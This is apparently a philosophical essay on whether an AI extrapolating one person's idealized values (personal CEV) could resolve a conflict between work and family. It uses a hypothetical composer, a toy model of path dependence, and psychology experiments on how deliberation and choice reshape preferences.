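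The AI's influence over her answer is harder to deal with. A capable AI could predict how Ana would answer each wording of the question, so by choosing the wording it would in effect choose her answer. She might answer differently if asked whether she could bear to stop composing than if asked whether she could bear to miss the children's last years at home. If the AI chose the wording at random, it would leave her answer to chance without telling her. It could instead ask in several ways, both in the studio and at home, and show her any answers that differed. This wouldn't remove its influence, but she would at least know that her answer depended on how the AI asked.

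The AI can also misread what she tells it. Wang notes that someone who chooses Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating, and the choice looks the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting preference data for AI, which makes people pick a winner and doesn't let them say that the options are incomparable. If the AI forced Ana to choose and recorded the result as her rate of exchange, it would defeat the purpose of asking her, so it should let her answer "neither". Wang doubts that most people can tell incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones, but Chang's whipped cream provides a rough test for equality.

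The most serious objection is that the actual Ana may choose worse than any of her extrapolated selves would. She might never decide and just drift, which every function in the set ranks last. If the AI picked one of the other three lives at random, her expected scores would be about 0.63 for work and 0.55 for family, instead of 0.2 for each. So if she is sure to drift, the unanimity rule favours the random pick over handing the choice back. Carlsmith similarly grants that his own idealized selves might disagree with one another, yet almost any of them might create a better world, from his own point of view, than he would without further reflection.

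Defenders of leaving the choice to Ana therefore can't rely on her being the best judge. They can reply that the AI can still tell her everything the extrapolated Anas agree on, including that drifting is a mistake, and warn her when she starts to drift. If the extrapolated Anas would all choose family life after learning something she doesn't know, she should learn it before she decides. But if they know everything relevant and still disagree, more knowledge would not settle the matter for her, and none of them has an obviously better claim to decide than she does. The case for leaving the choice to her is therefore strong only if they would still disagree after ideal reflection.

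## Whether ideal reflection would end the conflict, and whether the procedure picks the winner

Ideal reflection might bring all of Ana's extrapolated selves into agreement. But somebody has to decide how the simulated Ana reflects, and a different decision might have led her selves to agree on a different side of the conflict. If so, the agreement would come more from the procedure than from her.

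### What facts can settle

On the Humean view, people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. Ana can learn how audiences will receive her next quartet and how many more years her children will live at home. She can't learn from either fact how much a quartet matters compared with a year of family dinners. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith argues that if partial knowledge isn't enough to rank two things that someone values for their own sake, complete knowledge isn't either, because the gap between facts and values remains.

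Carlsmith suspects that idealization seems more powerful than it is because people have easy cases in mind. His example is Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy but would stop caring in this way if he knew that Doggo is a simple robot with no feelings. Carlsmith thinks this is basically the only one of the eight cases he uses to introduce idealization that involves such a straightforward mistake. In another of the eight, Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two. Giovanni would give up the third belief if he had to give one up, but someone else with the same information might give up the second.

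However, learning facts does change what people want for its own sake, as Hubin's taste for dangerous sports showed. In a similar case from Carlsmith, Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives and is still inclined to spend it on a grand piano, but he would want to donate it if he saw the effects of saving those lives. So the Humean argument doesn't predict that Ana will stay divided. Reflection is a process in her brain, so a year of close attention to her children might end the conflict whether or not it gave her a new reason.

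If the Humean view is right, the argument does show that Ana's information would not have required this result. An equally informed Ana who put music first would have made no mistake. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion, which his information permits but does not require. The convert now wants his ordinary self to convert too, but the ordinary self would be unreasonable to convert just because he was told of this wish. An informed Ana's new devotion to her family could be like that conversion.

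Moral realists, who think there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, would reject the Humean starting point. If it is true that Ana's family matters more than her quartets, enough reflection might reveal it. But on some realist views, people can accept a truth about value without feeling any new motivation, so Ana could know that her family matters more and still want to be in the studio.

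### One judge for two lives

Even if facts could rank Ana's two lives, someone would have to take in all the facts at once. Connie Rosati argued in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that no single informed adviser could do this. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains that trying licorice ice cream instead of peach leaves your tastes unchanged, so you can compare the two. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

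Sobel's worry about amnesia concerned how an adviser could collect the experiences of many lives. Rosati's problem would remain even if a machine could do this. Suppose Ana would hear a quiet house as freedom after thirty years alone, but as loss after thirty years at the centre of a large family. A judge who could hear it both ways would need a further standpoint from which to compare them, and more information about each would not supply one. Shemmer argues more generally that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view all at once to compare them, and that occupying one excludes occupying another. He thinks this objection defeats the usual form of the theory.

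Norlin is less convinced, because he thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, which doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what Ana would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. This weaker requirement is more realistic, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she already knows both lives fairly well and is still torn. A parliament of simulated Anas wouldn't need a single judge, but it would bring back the problem of comparing what is at stake for each delegate.

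In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) turns Rosati's problem into a dilemma. He imagines Greenie, who has ordinary desires and a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her possible ideal selves include a marine biologist, a green-tech investment banker and an eco-terrorist. If one ideal self could take in all these lives and found them equally attractive, Greenie would have a list of options and no way to choose among them. If no self could take them all in, she would have many ideal selves who disagreed. The terrorist would despise the more moderate selves for doing so little, partly because they all started with the same love of nature.

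Horne also points out that information can add options as well as remove them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it, so idealization could give them something new to want. Similarly, Ana might learn about a third life, perhaps running a village music school, that competes with the two she is already considering.

These arguments are strongest when each choice would make Ana a very different person. She can compare three studio days a week with four without becoming a different person. Full information might therefore settle many of her smaller questions but leave the largest one open.

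### Never, or not yet

If a simulated Ana were still torn after a thousand years, she might still make up her mind in the next century. Discussions often obscure this by using "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. According to *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, philosophers usually mean a temporary fit among someone's judgments, which a new argument can upset. Yudkowsky and many others on the forum mean a stable final state, perhaps reached after the person has considered every possible argument. The comment points out that nobody knows whether a given person has such a state. They might have several, depending on the order in which they consider the arguments, or they might have none and move forever among the same few positions as they revisit old arguments.

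In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes six positions he considers plausible, without claiming to know which is true. In one, there are no facts about what people should value, but each person's reflection converges, so they can reasonably call the result their real values. In another, reflection diverges, and the result may depend on whether the person had coffee before starting.

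A single long run could reveal muddle, if it ended with Ana still torn, but it couldn't reveal spread, which is a difference between runs. An AI would do better to start one simulated Ana in the studio and another in the kitchen, and check whether their views converge. If both have stopped changing and still disagree, more time is unlikely to bring them to agree.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, gives a reason to expect the two Anas to drift apart. It describes moral reflection as a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. The essay is about different people, but the comparison also fits two copies of one person if nothing pulls them back toward each other. The two Anas' shared memories and the two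 loves they have in common might pull them back.

Even if every run of the extrapolation resolved the person's inner conflicts, the runs might not agree with each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Copies of one person have more in common than the members of a community, so they may converge more easily.

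An AI should ask whether Ana's conflict would survive reflection that she could still follow. It doesn't need to know what would happen after infinite reflection. If the conflict would end only after a million years of thought and self-change, Yudkowsky's rule about distance would give that far-off Ana little power over the present one. The conflict has already lasted through years of her thinking about it, which is some evidence that it would survive more reflection of that kind.

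### Who decides how Ana reflects

Carlsmith asks what could make one idealization procedure the right one for a person. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Reading it looks like brainwashing to him beforehand, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. A designer deciding whether the altruist's idealized self should have read the novel could appeal to a standard independent of the altruist's attitudes, to his actual attitudes, or to the attitudes he would have after idealization. Carlsmith finds serious problems with all three.

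Full information is the best candidate for an independent standard, because someone who has it has learned everything the world can teach them. But it leaves open what order to learn things in and what to do with the results. People who seek a reflective equilibrium, for example, must decide how much simplicity should count against an intuition they hold strongly. Physicists can ask which balance tends to lead to the truth, but if a person's values are *defined* as the result of reflection, there is no earlier truth to check against. Other supposed improvements, such as empathy or calm, have the same problem. Ana might judge a publishing contract better when she is calm, but calm could also make her miss what matters about her daughter's recital.

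Forethought calls these choices "free parameters". They include which arguments count as persuasive, how far a person is willing to move from their starting views, and whether and how to resolve inner incoherence. The last is Ana's original problem. A designer who hopes the procedure will resolve her conflict can't finish specifying the procedure without a rule for resolving conflicts.

Even the setting involves choices like this. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), imagines reflecting in a comfortable mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and simulated copies of yourself to experiment on. You would still have to decide whether to go alone, which could make you lonely, or to bring people you love, whose values you might then adopt out of sympathy. The outside world would be on pause, so nothing would feel urgent. For Ana, this pause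 could decide the outcome. With nobody waiting for dinner and her children not getting older, she might conclude that music and family don't conflict, and then go home, where her time is limited again.

Gloor also thinks that reflection may never end if a person stays completely open-minded, because at some point they have to form convictions. Since people must make judgment calls just to set up their reflection, he sees no general reason they shouldn't form some other convictions equally early.

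A designer could let Ana choose the procedure according to her actual attitudes. This respects her, but she is divided about how to reflect, and Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. Her choice would also be beyond criticism. If her favourite procedure led to the conclusion that she should give up composing, she might reasonably take that as evidence against the procedure, but she couldn't do so if her present preference had already made it final.

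This answer also gives meta-preferences more authority than is justified. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people side with her wish, but probably because cruelty is bad rather than because the wish is a meta-preference. Suppose instead that Harriet felt pity for the co-worker and wished she were more callous. Her wish would still be a meta-preference, but few people would side with it. Meta-preferences are also values, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, so they can conflict in the same way.

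A smoker's wish to quit usually reflects some thought about health and money, while the craving reflects none. That is a reason to weight the wish according to the thinking behind it, but not to let every meta-preference override whatever it opposes.

**Ana's idealized attitudes.** The designer could use the procedure that an idealized Ana would choose, but this is circular, because the designer would first have to know how to idealize her. The designer might escape the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting Ana would approve of. Carlsmith objects that "Self-ratification is too cheap." If someone brainwashed him into valuing only paperclips, he could easily approve of the brainwashing, because it helped him see the value of paperclips. A procedure that removed either of Ana's loves could pass the same test, since she might be glad of the change afterwards.

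A designer who adds more checks still has no natural place to stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for a thousand years each. He asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Some procedures can still be better than others, and personal CEV doesn't need a perfect one. But where reasonable procedures disagree about Ana, an AI using personal CEV would have to pick one, and its choice would not be neutral.

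### How a procedure shifts the balance

In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that a human doesn't seem to be a single coherent entity, so different idealization processes could lead to different balances between a person's conflicting desires or ways of being. He thinks this is more obvious in groups, where the early steps of a process can change who has power. Power could also shift within a single person if some parts grew more than others, which was Kulveit and Hadshar's worry.

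A toy model illustrates the effect. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a theory of how people think. Let *w* be the influence of Ana's work part over her reflection, so that her family part has the remaining 1 − *w*. Each round of reflection changes *w* as follows:

new w = w^k / (w^k + (1 − w)^k)

The number *k* describes how the procedure changes each part's influence from one round to the next. If *k* is 1, influence stays the same. If *k* is 2, the stronger part gains influence, as it might if Ana spent most of her thinking time on whichever subject already absorbed her more. If *k* is 0.5, the weaker part gains influence, as it might if a chair kept calling on whoever had spoken least. Ana starts with *w* at 0.55 in all three cases.

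| Round | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.502 |

With *k* at 2, the work part's influence passes 0.99 in five rounds, and an observer might conclude that Ana was really a composer. With *k* at 1, her conflict stays as it was. With *k* at 0.5, the two parts move toward equal influence. Only the procedure differs between the columns. Ana's mood at the start can matter just as much. If she began at 0.45 after a good weekend at home, the procedure with *k* at 2 would leave her work part with 0.002.

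The model also shows path dependence. Suppose Ana hears an argument for family life that multiplies the ratio of her family part's influence to her work part's by 1.5. With *k* at 2, her work part ends at about 0.001 if she hears the argument before the first round. If she hears it after the third round, her work part ends at 0.99, because its lead is already so large that the argument has little effect. With *k* at 1, her work part ends at 0.45 whenever she hears it.

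The model leaves out the possibility that one side is right. If each round brought Ana better reasons to compose, the growth in the first column could reflect learning. But the numbers would look the same if her work part were winning only because it was already ahead. An AI would have to examine what changed her mind, because her growing certainty doesn't show that she learned anything.

Christiano suggested that people take "little baby steps", each of which ratifies the next, instead of accepting any idealization that approves of itself. They would start with whatever is most urgent and most obviously broken, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict. This improves on plain self-ratification because the first approval comes from someone who still has all her present wishes. Carlsmith thought this version was reasonable to defer to. But Christiano expected the easy steps to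 run out soon, leaving hard questions about which idealizations are best, and he thought even the apparently simple steps involved value judgments.

Small steps can still add up to a large change, as they did in Armstrong's story. If *k* is 1.1, the first round raises the work part's share of Ana's influence only from 0.55 to 0.555, and no later round raises it by much more than two percentage points. After ten rounds the share is 0.63, and an observer who stopped there might report a stable conflict. After 33 rounds it is above 0.99. If only the stronger part had to approve each step, it would have no reason to object to any of them. If both parts had to agree, the family part could block the first step, but it could also block real learning that favoured music. The AI could reduce this problem by showing the present Ana both the next step and where the whole path leads.

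### The parts that reflection tends to favour

Nobody has measured anything like *k* in a real person, but there are reasons to think that some parts of a person do better under reflection than others. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that extrapolation favours abstract ideals. A strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike in daily life, since ideology has little bearing on whether someone is polite or arrogant, but they would redesign the universe in very different ways. The post predicts that this distant, abstract thinking will dominate when people are asked, as part of CEV, who they wish they were.

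The post is about disagreement between people, but the same bias could affect Ana. Suppose the part of her that cares about work has views about art and sacrifice that she can defend at length. The part that cares about family shows mostly in small things, such as looking up when she hears the front door. If a procedure required Ana to explain her ideals, her answers would reflect the first part much more than the second.

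Yudkowsky replied that the AI would mostly leave out abstract thinking, except where it would affect concrete situations people live through. The AI should ask what a Christian fundamentalist would do if they anticipated the same events as the AI, rather than tell them that God doesn't exist and model them screaming at it. For Ana, this would mean simulating her on a particular evening with the studio door open. That would help, but Yudkowsky said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he proposed CEV and was still unsure where the balance between "verbal decision and urges" should lie.

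Long-term wishes may have an advantage too. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, written under Ngo's mentorship, describes preferences as competing for attention. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. The two values rarely conflict, but they do when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. He is likely to feel guilty about whichever value loses, and may make amends by donating to an animal charity or being especially grateful to his family. So what Bob concludes on reflection may depend on which value his surroundings have brought to mind.

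A commenter on the post explains why long-term motives tend to win. Someone with a hangover wants to be productive and so has a reason to commit to drinking less. Their wish for fun is mostly about the present, so it gives them little reason to resist that commitment. The wish to be productive wins because it leads them to plan ahead, and winning this way doesn't show that it matters more. The commenter adds that many people keep partying anyway, partly because friends and advertising revive the wish for fun, and partly because partying can become part of someone's identity.

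Ana's composing naturally involves long-term planning, since a quartet takes months and a body of work takes decades. Much of what she loves about her family happens on ordinary evenings, and one evening is harder to defend than a life's work. Her family part could compensate by adopting long-term goals of its own, such as having her children remember her as someone who was there. But if a procedure rewards planning, her family part still starts at a disadvantage because it has to learn to plan.

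The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives a reason not to assume that a person's more reflective side is the better one. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. When Huck gets a chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and he thinks this shows that he is weak and bad. Arpaly argues that Huck's considered judgment is wrong and that his reluctance responds to what really matters, because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, even though he never treats this as a reason when he deliberates.

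On the surface, Huck resembles Fred. Each has a strong feeling that conflicts with his principles, and each would like to be someone who didn't have it. If an AI always sided with the principle, it would save Steve's life but would also hand Jim over. Giving Huck more self-control, or making him more like the person he wished to be, could make things worse.

A defender of extrapolation can reply that a better-informed Huck would give up the principle. That seems likely, but it depends on the order of the steps. If the procedure strengthened his self-control first, it might weaken his sympathy for Jim before he learned why the principle was false. As in the Rat Man's case, an AI should find out what a disowned feeling is about before suppressing it. But it shouldn't favour unreflective feelings as a rule, since Fred's hatred is one of them.

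### When different procedures agree

Much of this would matter less if very different procedures all gave the same answer about Ana, because it would then make little difference who had chosen the procedure. Carlsmith grants that some agreement is likely even if his idealized selves differ a lot. Few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks or making as much helium as possible. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting rule may still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. Nearly every sensible procedure would probably tell Ana not to burn her manuscripts or abandon her children. An AI could give these answers real authority, because she wouldn't reach different ones by reflecting in some other reasonable way.

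Smith's original claim about rational agents would have guaranteed much more agreement than this. Without that claim, an AI has to look for agreement one question at a time, and its choice of which procedures to compare matters. In the toy model, all three procedures leave Ana's work part with more than half of the influence if she starts at 0.55, and with less than half if she starts at 0.45. An AI that varied only the procedure would find complete agreement either way and might miss how much the result depended on the day it started. It would need to vary the starting day too, along with the setting, the order of the arguments and how much Ana had to put into words.

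If an AI uses language models to simulate Ana's reflection, the models could add order effects of their own. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested how five models ranked moral principles by giving them the same tradeoffs in two opposite orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the order alone changed the ranking or whether the model had a consistent one. In one case, a principle fell from first place to second-last. The study tested the models' own moral judgments, so it doesn't show how well they would simulate someone else's. But a designer would want to rule out that Ana's final ranking came from the order of the prompts.

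Training a model to be more consistent doesn't remove the problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for their own moral arguments. After this training, reordering the options on a test of moral choices changed their answers about half as often, but the models were also more willing to accept a user's framing of the question. If someone asked such a model whether Ana was selfish to keep composing, it might give the same answer however the options were ordered, because each time it had accepted that selfishness was the issue.

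So agreement between procedures counts most when they have different biases. An AI could compare a version of Ana who argues everything through alone with one who lives each life for a while and says little about it. If both put family first, whether they started in the studio or in the kitchen, Ana would have good reason to take that result seriously. If they disagreed, the AI should show her both results.

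## What experiments on deliberation show

Suppose an AI simulates Ana thinking for a long time, and she ends up saying that music matters more to her than family. The thinking may have revealed a priority she already had, or it may have created one. Psychologists have studied small versions of this problem for decades, mostly with people choosing between snacks, posters or job offers. The participants thought for minutes, in ordinary moods and with ordinary memories, so the results provide little direct evidence about what a thousand years of ideal reflection would do. But a simulation of Ana would start from a mind much like theirs. If ordinary thinking distorts people's values, the simulation's designer has to remove the distortion or explain why it is harmless.

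### Ratings that move toward the choice

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to judge a fictional libel case. A software company called Quest was suing Smith, an investor who had posted a negative message about it online shortly before its share price collapsed. The two sides disagreed on six points. For example, Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which was subject to libel law, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which was not. The students rated claims like these from −5 to 5 before they heard about the case, and again after giving a verdict.

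The verdicts split almost evenly, but three-quarters of the students in the first experiment were highly confident in theirs. The table shows their average ratings, with positive numbers favouring Quest.

| Experiment | Verdict | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 students, a few minutes apart | Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 48 students, a few minutes apart | Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
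| 19 students, a week apart | Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| 19 students, a week apart | Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

In the second experiment, the two groups started almost identical but ended far apart. That experiment was small, and in the first one an early opinion about regulating the internet did predict the verdict. Still, a person doesn't seem to need much of an initial leaning to end up firmly on one side.

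Students' ratings of the six points also became correlated, though they had been mostly unrelated before the case. Afterwards, someone who thought Smith had acted out of spite was also likely to think that the internet resembled a newspaper, although neither claim supports the other.

Some of the students rated the arguments an extra time before giving a verdict, while they waited for another judge's decision that they believed would be relevant to their own. Their ratings had already shifted by then and hardly moved further after the verdict, so the students weren't just defending a verdict they had already given. They might have made up their minds privately, but six of the 30 students in this condition later switched sides, so at least some were still undecided.

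In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one fact, telling some students that Smith had a history of constructive criticism and others that he had a history of harming companies. Of those told he had harmed companies, 78% sided with Quest, compared with 28% of those told he had been constructive. The students' views also shifted on whether Smith's message was well founded and whether it had caused the collapse. Their views on free speech and on the newspaper comparison moved in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

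Something similar could mislead an AI that simulates Ana. Suppose the simulated Ana hears one persuasive argument about her daughter and then thinks less of her last quartet, decides that she never liked the studio much, and worries less about money. The AI might count four independent reasons for her to choose family, when the last three are effects of the first. It could check by asking her about the quartet in a separate run where the argument about her daughter never comes up.

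Legal arguments are partly about what is true, whereas Ana's problem is about what she wants. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found a similar shift in preferences. They had 80 students choose between two imaginary jobs, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with better pay and more holiday. The researchers also put one of the jobs in a fun part of town, which strongly affected the students' choices. The students then rated the other features of their chosen job as more desirable than before, and generally gave more weight to the features that favoured it.

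The result was weaker when the researchers removed the difference in location and tested another 80 students. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores favoured the better-paid job, the average score of those who chose that job moved from −0.07 to −0.27. The other group's average moved only from 0.06 to 0.11, which could be due to chance. The shifts were smaller than in the legal case, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone's preferences had reversed.

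*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) found the same pattern in later experiments with a different legal case. When people changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to fit the new one. This is hard to explain if people always evaluate the facts first and base their decisions on those evaluations. It is also a problem for Armstrong's method, because if the AI collects Ana's partial preferences while she is deciding, they will already lean toward the life she is about to choose.

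### How long the shift lasts

These shifts seem to fade quickly, at least for imaginary jobs. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the job experiment with 28 students and asked them to rate the features again a week later. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average score in favour of the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of four groups. The researchers think people temporarily exaggerate preferences they already have, which helps them make a difficult choice without binding them later. They add that this may explain some regret, since people choose an option when it seems most attractive and live with it after the exaggeration fades.

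An AI that stopped the simulation when Ana decided would therefore measure her values at their most lopsided. It would do better to let the simulated Ana spend some time on something else and then ask her about each part of her life separately. But her shift might last longer than the students' did. Simon and colleagues expect that people may rebuild a preference each time they revisit a decision. The students had no stake in the imaginary jobs and little reason to think about them again, whereas Ana would revisit her decision every time she heard her children through the studio door.

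The fading also matters for the worry that a small lead could grow round by round, as in the earlier toy model. If each round of reflection started from ratings that the last round had just inflated, Ana's work part could gain a little each time. Letting the ratings settle between rounds might prevent much of that growth. People in the job experiments made only one or two choices, so the results don't show whether the shifts would build up over hundreds of choices.

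The shift may also be partly due to learning. *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023) describes a model in which people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each option, and make it more precise by thinking harder when two options are close. To measure this as it happened, Lee and Holyoak had 178 online participants rate 100 snacks, choose between 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. Some participants made each choice by rating both snacks side by side.

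The ratings had already moved apart by the time people reported a choice. Choices were faster, more confident and more consistent when the gap was bigger. Afterwards the gap shrank but stayed larger than it had been at the start. The lasting gap fits the learning model, but the shrinkage is harder to explain because the model assumes that people keep the precision they gain. Learning also can't easily explain the legal case, where Smith's bad character gave students no better information about what had ruined Quest. People probably both learn what they value and exaggerate it. Ana might discover that she cares more about dinner with her children than she had thought, and also exaggerate how much more while she is deciding.

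Lee and Holyoak think the widening gap helps people choose. If they are right, a designer who removes the exaggeration from the simulated Ana may also remove part of what would have let her decide, and she might stay torn for that reason. If the designer leaves it in, her conflict might end because she exaggerated one side. So whether her conflict survives "ideal" reflection could depend on whether the designer counts a normal part of human decision-making as an error.

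### Whether choosing changes what people want

Over a long simulation, Ana would also make many smaller choices, and each might change her a little. In the standard experiment on this, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence of *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions don't fit together. On this view, having rejected something good is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

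Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana rates a year in the studio at 7 and a year at home at 6, then chooses the year at home. Her ratings are only a rough measure of what she wants, and her choice suggests that they overstated her preference for the studio, so if she rates both options again, her ratings will probably move toward home.

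To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints after the first ranking, as in the usual design. The other half chose only after the second ranking, so the choice couldn't have affected either ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the usual order and 1.75 places in the other group, before anyone in that group had chosen between them. The difference between the groups was well within chance. In a second study, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places in the usual order and 0.94 in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance.

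Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the standard design produces this pattern. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the theorem was wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The practical criticism still applied, and researchers began to correct for the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that made such corrections, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences modestly.

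But picking something because it is plainly better doesn't seem to make people like it more. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023) had people choose between a lottery and an obviously better or worse one. This let the researchers decide at random which lotteries people would pick, without deceiving anyone. They then offered each original lottery against a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had picked the original lotteries chose them over the new ones in 6.05 of 8 cases on average, and those who had rejected them did so in 6.02. The experiment didn't test choices like Ana's, which involve giving up something good.

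It is also unclear why choosing changes preferences when it does. In another classic test of dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers then measure whether the opinion changes. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* questioned whether that design provides robust evidence for dissonance theory. A designer who wanted a simulation without the effect of choosing would therefore have trouble knowing what to remove.

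The designer could still measure the effect by borrowing Chen and Risen's method. One copy of Ana would rate her two lives, spend a simulated year in the studio by choice, and rate them again. Another copy would have the same experiences but make no choice until after the second rating. If only the first copy came to think less of family life, the AI should suspect that choosing had caused the change. This comparison would be better controlled than one between groups of students, because both copies start out as the same person.

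Ana might not notice that anything had changed. A week after giving their verdicts, Holyoak and Simon's second group tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had sided with Quest were about right, but those who had sided with Smith remembered an average of −1.32 when the real figure was −0.30. With so few students, the difference between the two groups' memories was only marginally significant. *Positive Illusions* (2005) also found, in two year-long studies of graduating students looking for jobs, that the students thought their preferences had been more consistent than they were. Those with this illusion felt better during the search and were more satisfied with the outcome. If an extrapolated Ana is content and says she always wanted this life, the AI should compare that with what she said at the start.

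### Thinking about reasons

A simulated Ana would probably spend a lot of time explaining herself, and this can also change what people choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked students to evaluate posters and then let them take one home. Some students first had to think about why they liked or disliked each poster, while a control group explained their choice of degree subject instead. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two of the posters were a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including captioned photographs of cats. The control group rated the two art posters about 7 out of 9 and the humorous ones about 4, and 95% of them took home an art poster.

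The students who had thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from the other students, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. Most people find it easier to say why a captioned cat is funny than to say what they like about water lilies.

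The earlier *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reported related results. In one study, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. In another, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing reasons again led people away from expert opinion. Both papers predate routine preregistration in psychology. Neither expert agreement nor satisfaction after three weeks is an ideal measure of a good choice, and there are no experts to rate Ana's two lives.

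Still, the poster study supports the earlier suspicion that a procedure which makes Ana justify herself will favour her work side. If the AI asks her why she likes having her son read in the same room while she cooks, she may give a reason about childhood development that isn't her real one. But if a copy of her who never had to explain anything chose differently, that choice wouldn't automatically be right, since Ana may have prejudices she would drop once she tried to defend them.

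Reasons seem to have much less effect on people who have already decided. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reasons against it made people slightly more likely to switch, but most kept their original decision whatever they read. People also rated the reasons for their choice as better than the reasons against it.

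This looks inconsistent with the poster study, where thinking about reasons did change which posters people took home. The difference may be due to timing, since Wilson's students looked for reasons before they chose, while Stanley's participants read them afterwards, when they already had a position to defend. If so, an AI that asks the simulated Ana for a decision and then presents arguments against it will probably find that she doesn't change her mind. Her consistency could look like a deeply held value when it is mostly the effect of having answered first. The AI should present the arguments before asking for a decision.

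Training and extra time may do little to protect people's judgments from the effects of order and wording. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested professional philosophers on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They also used a public health problem that can be worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The order of the cases and the wording affected the philosophers about as much as they affected other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems did no better.

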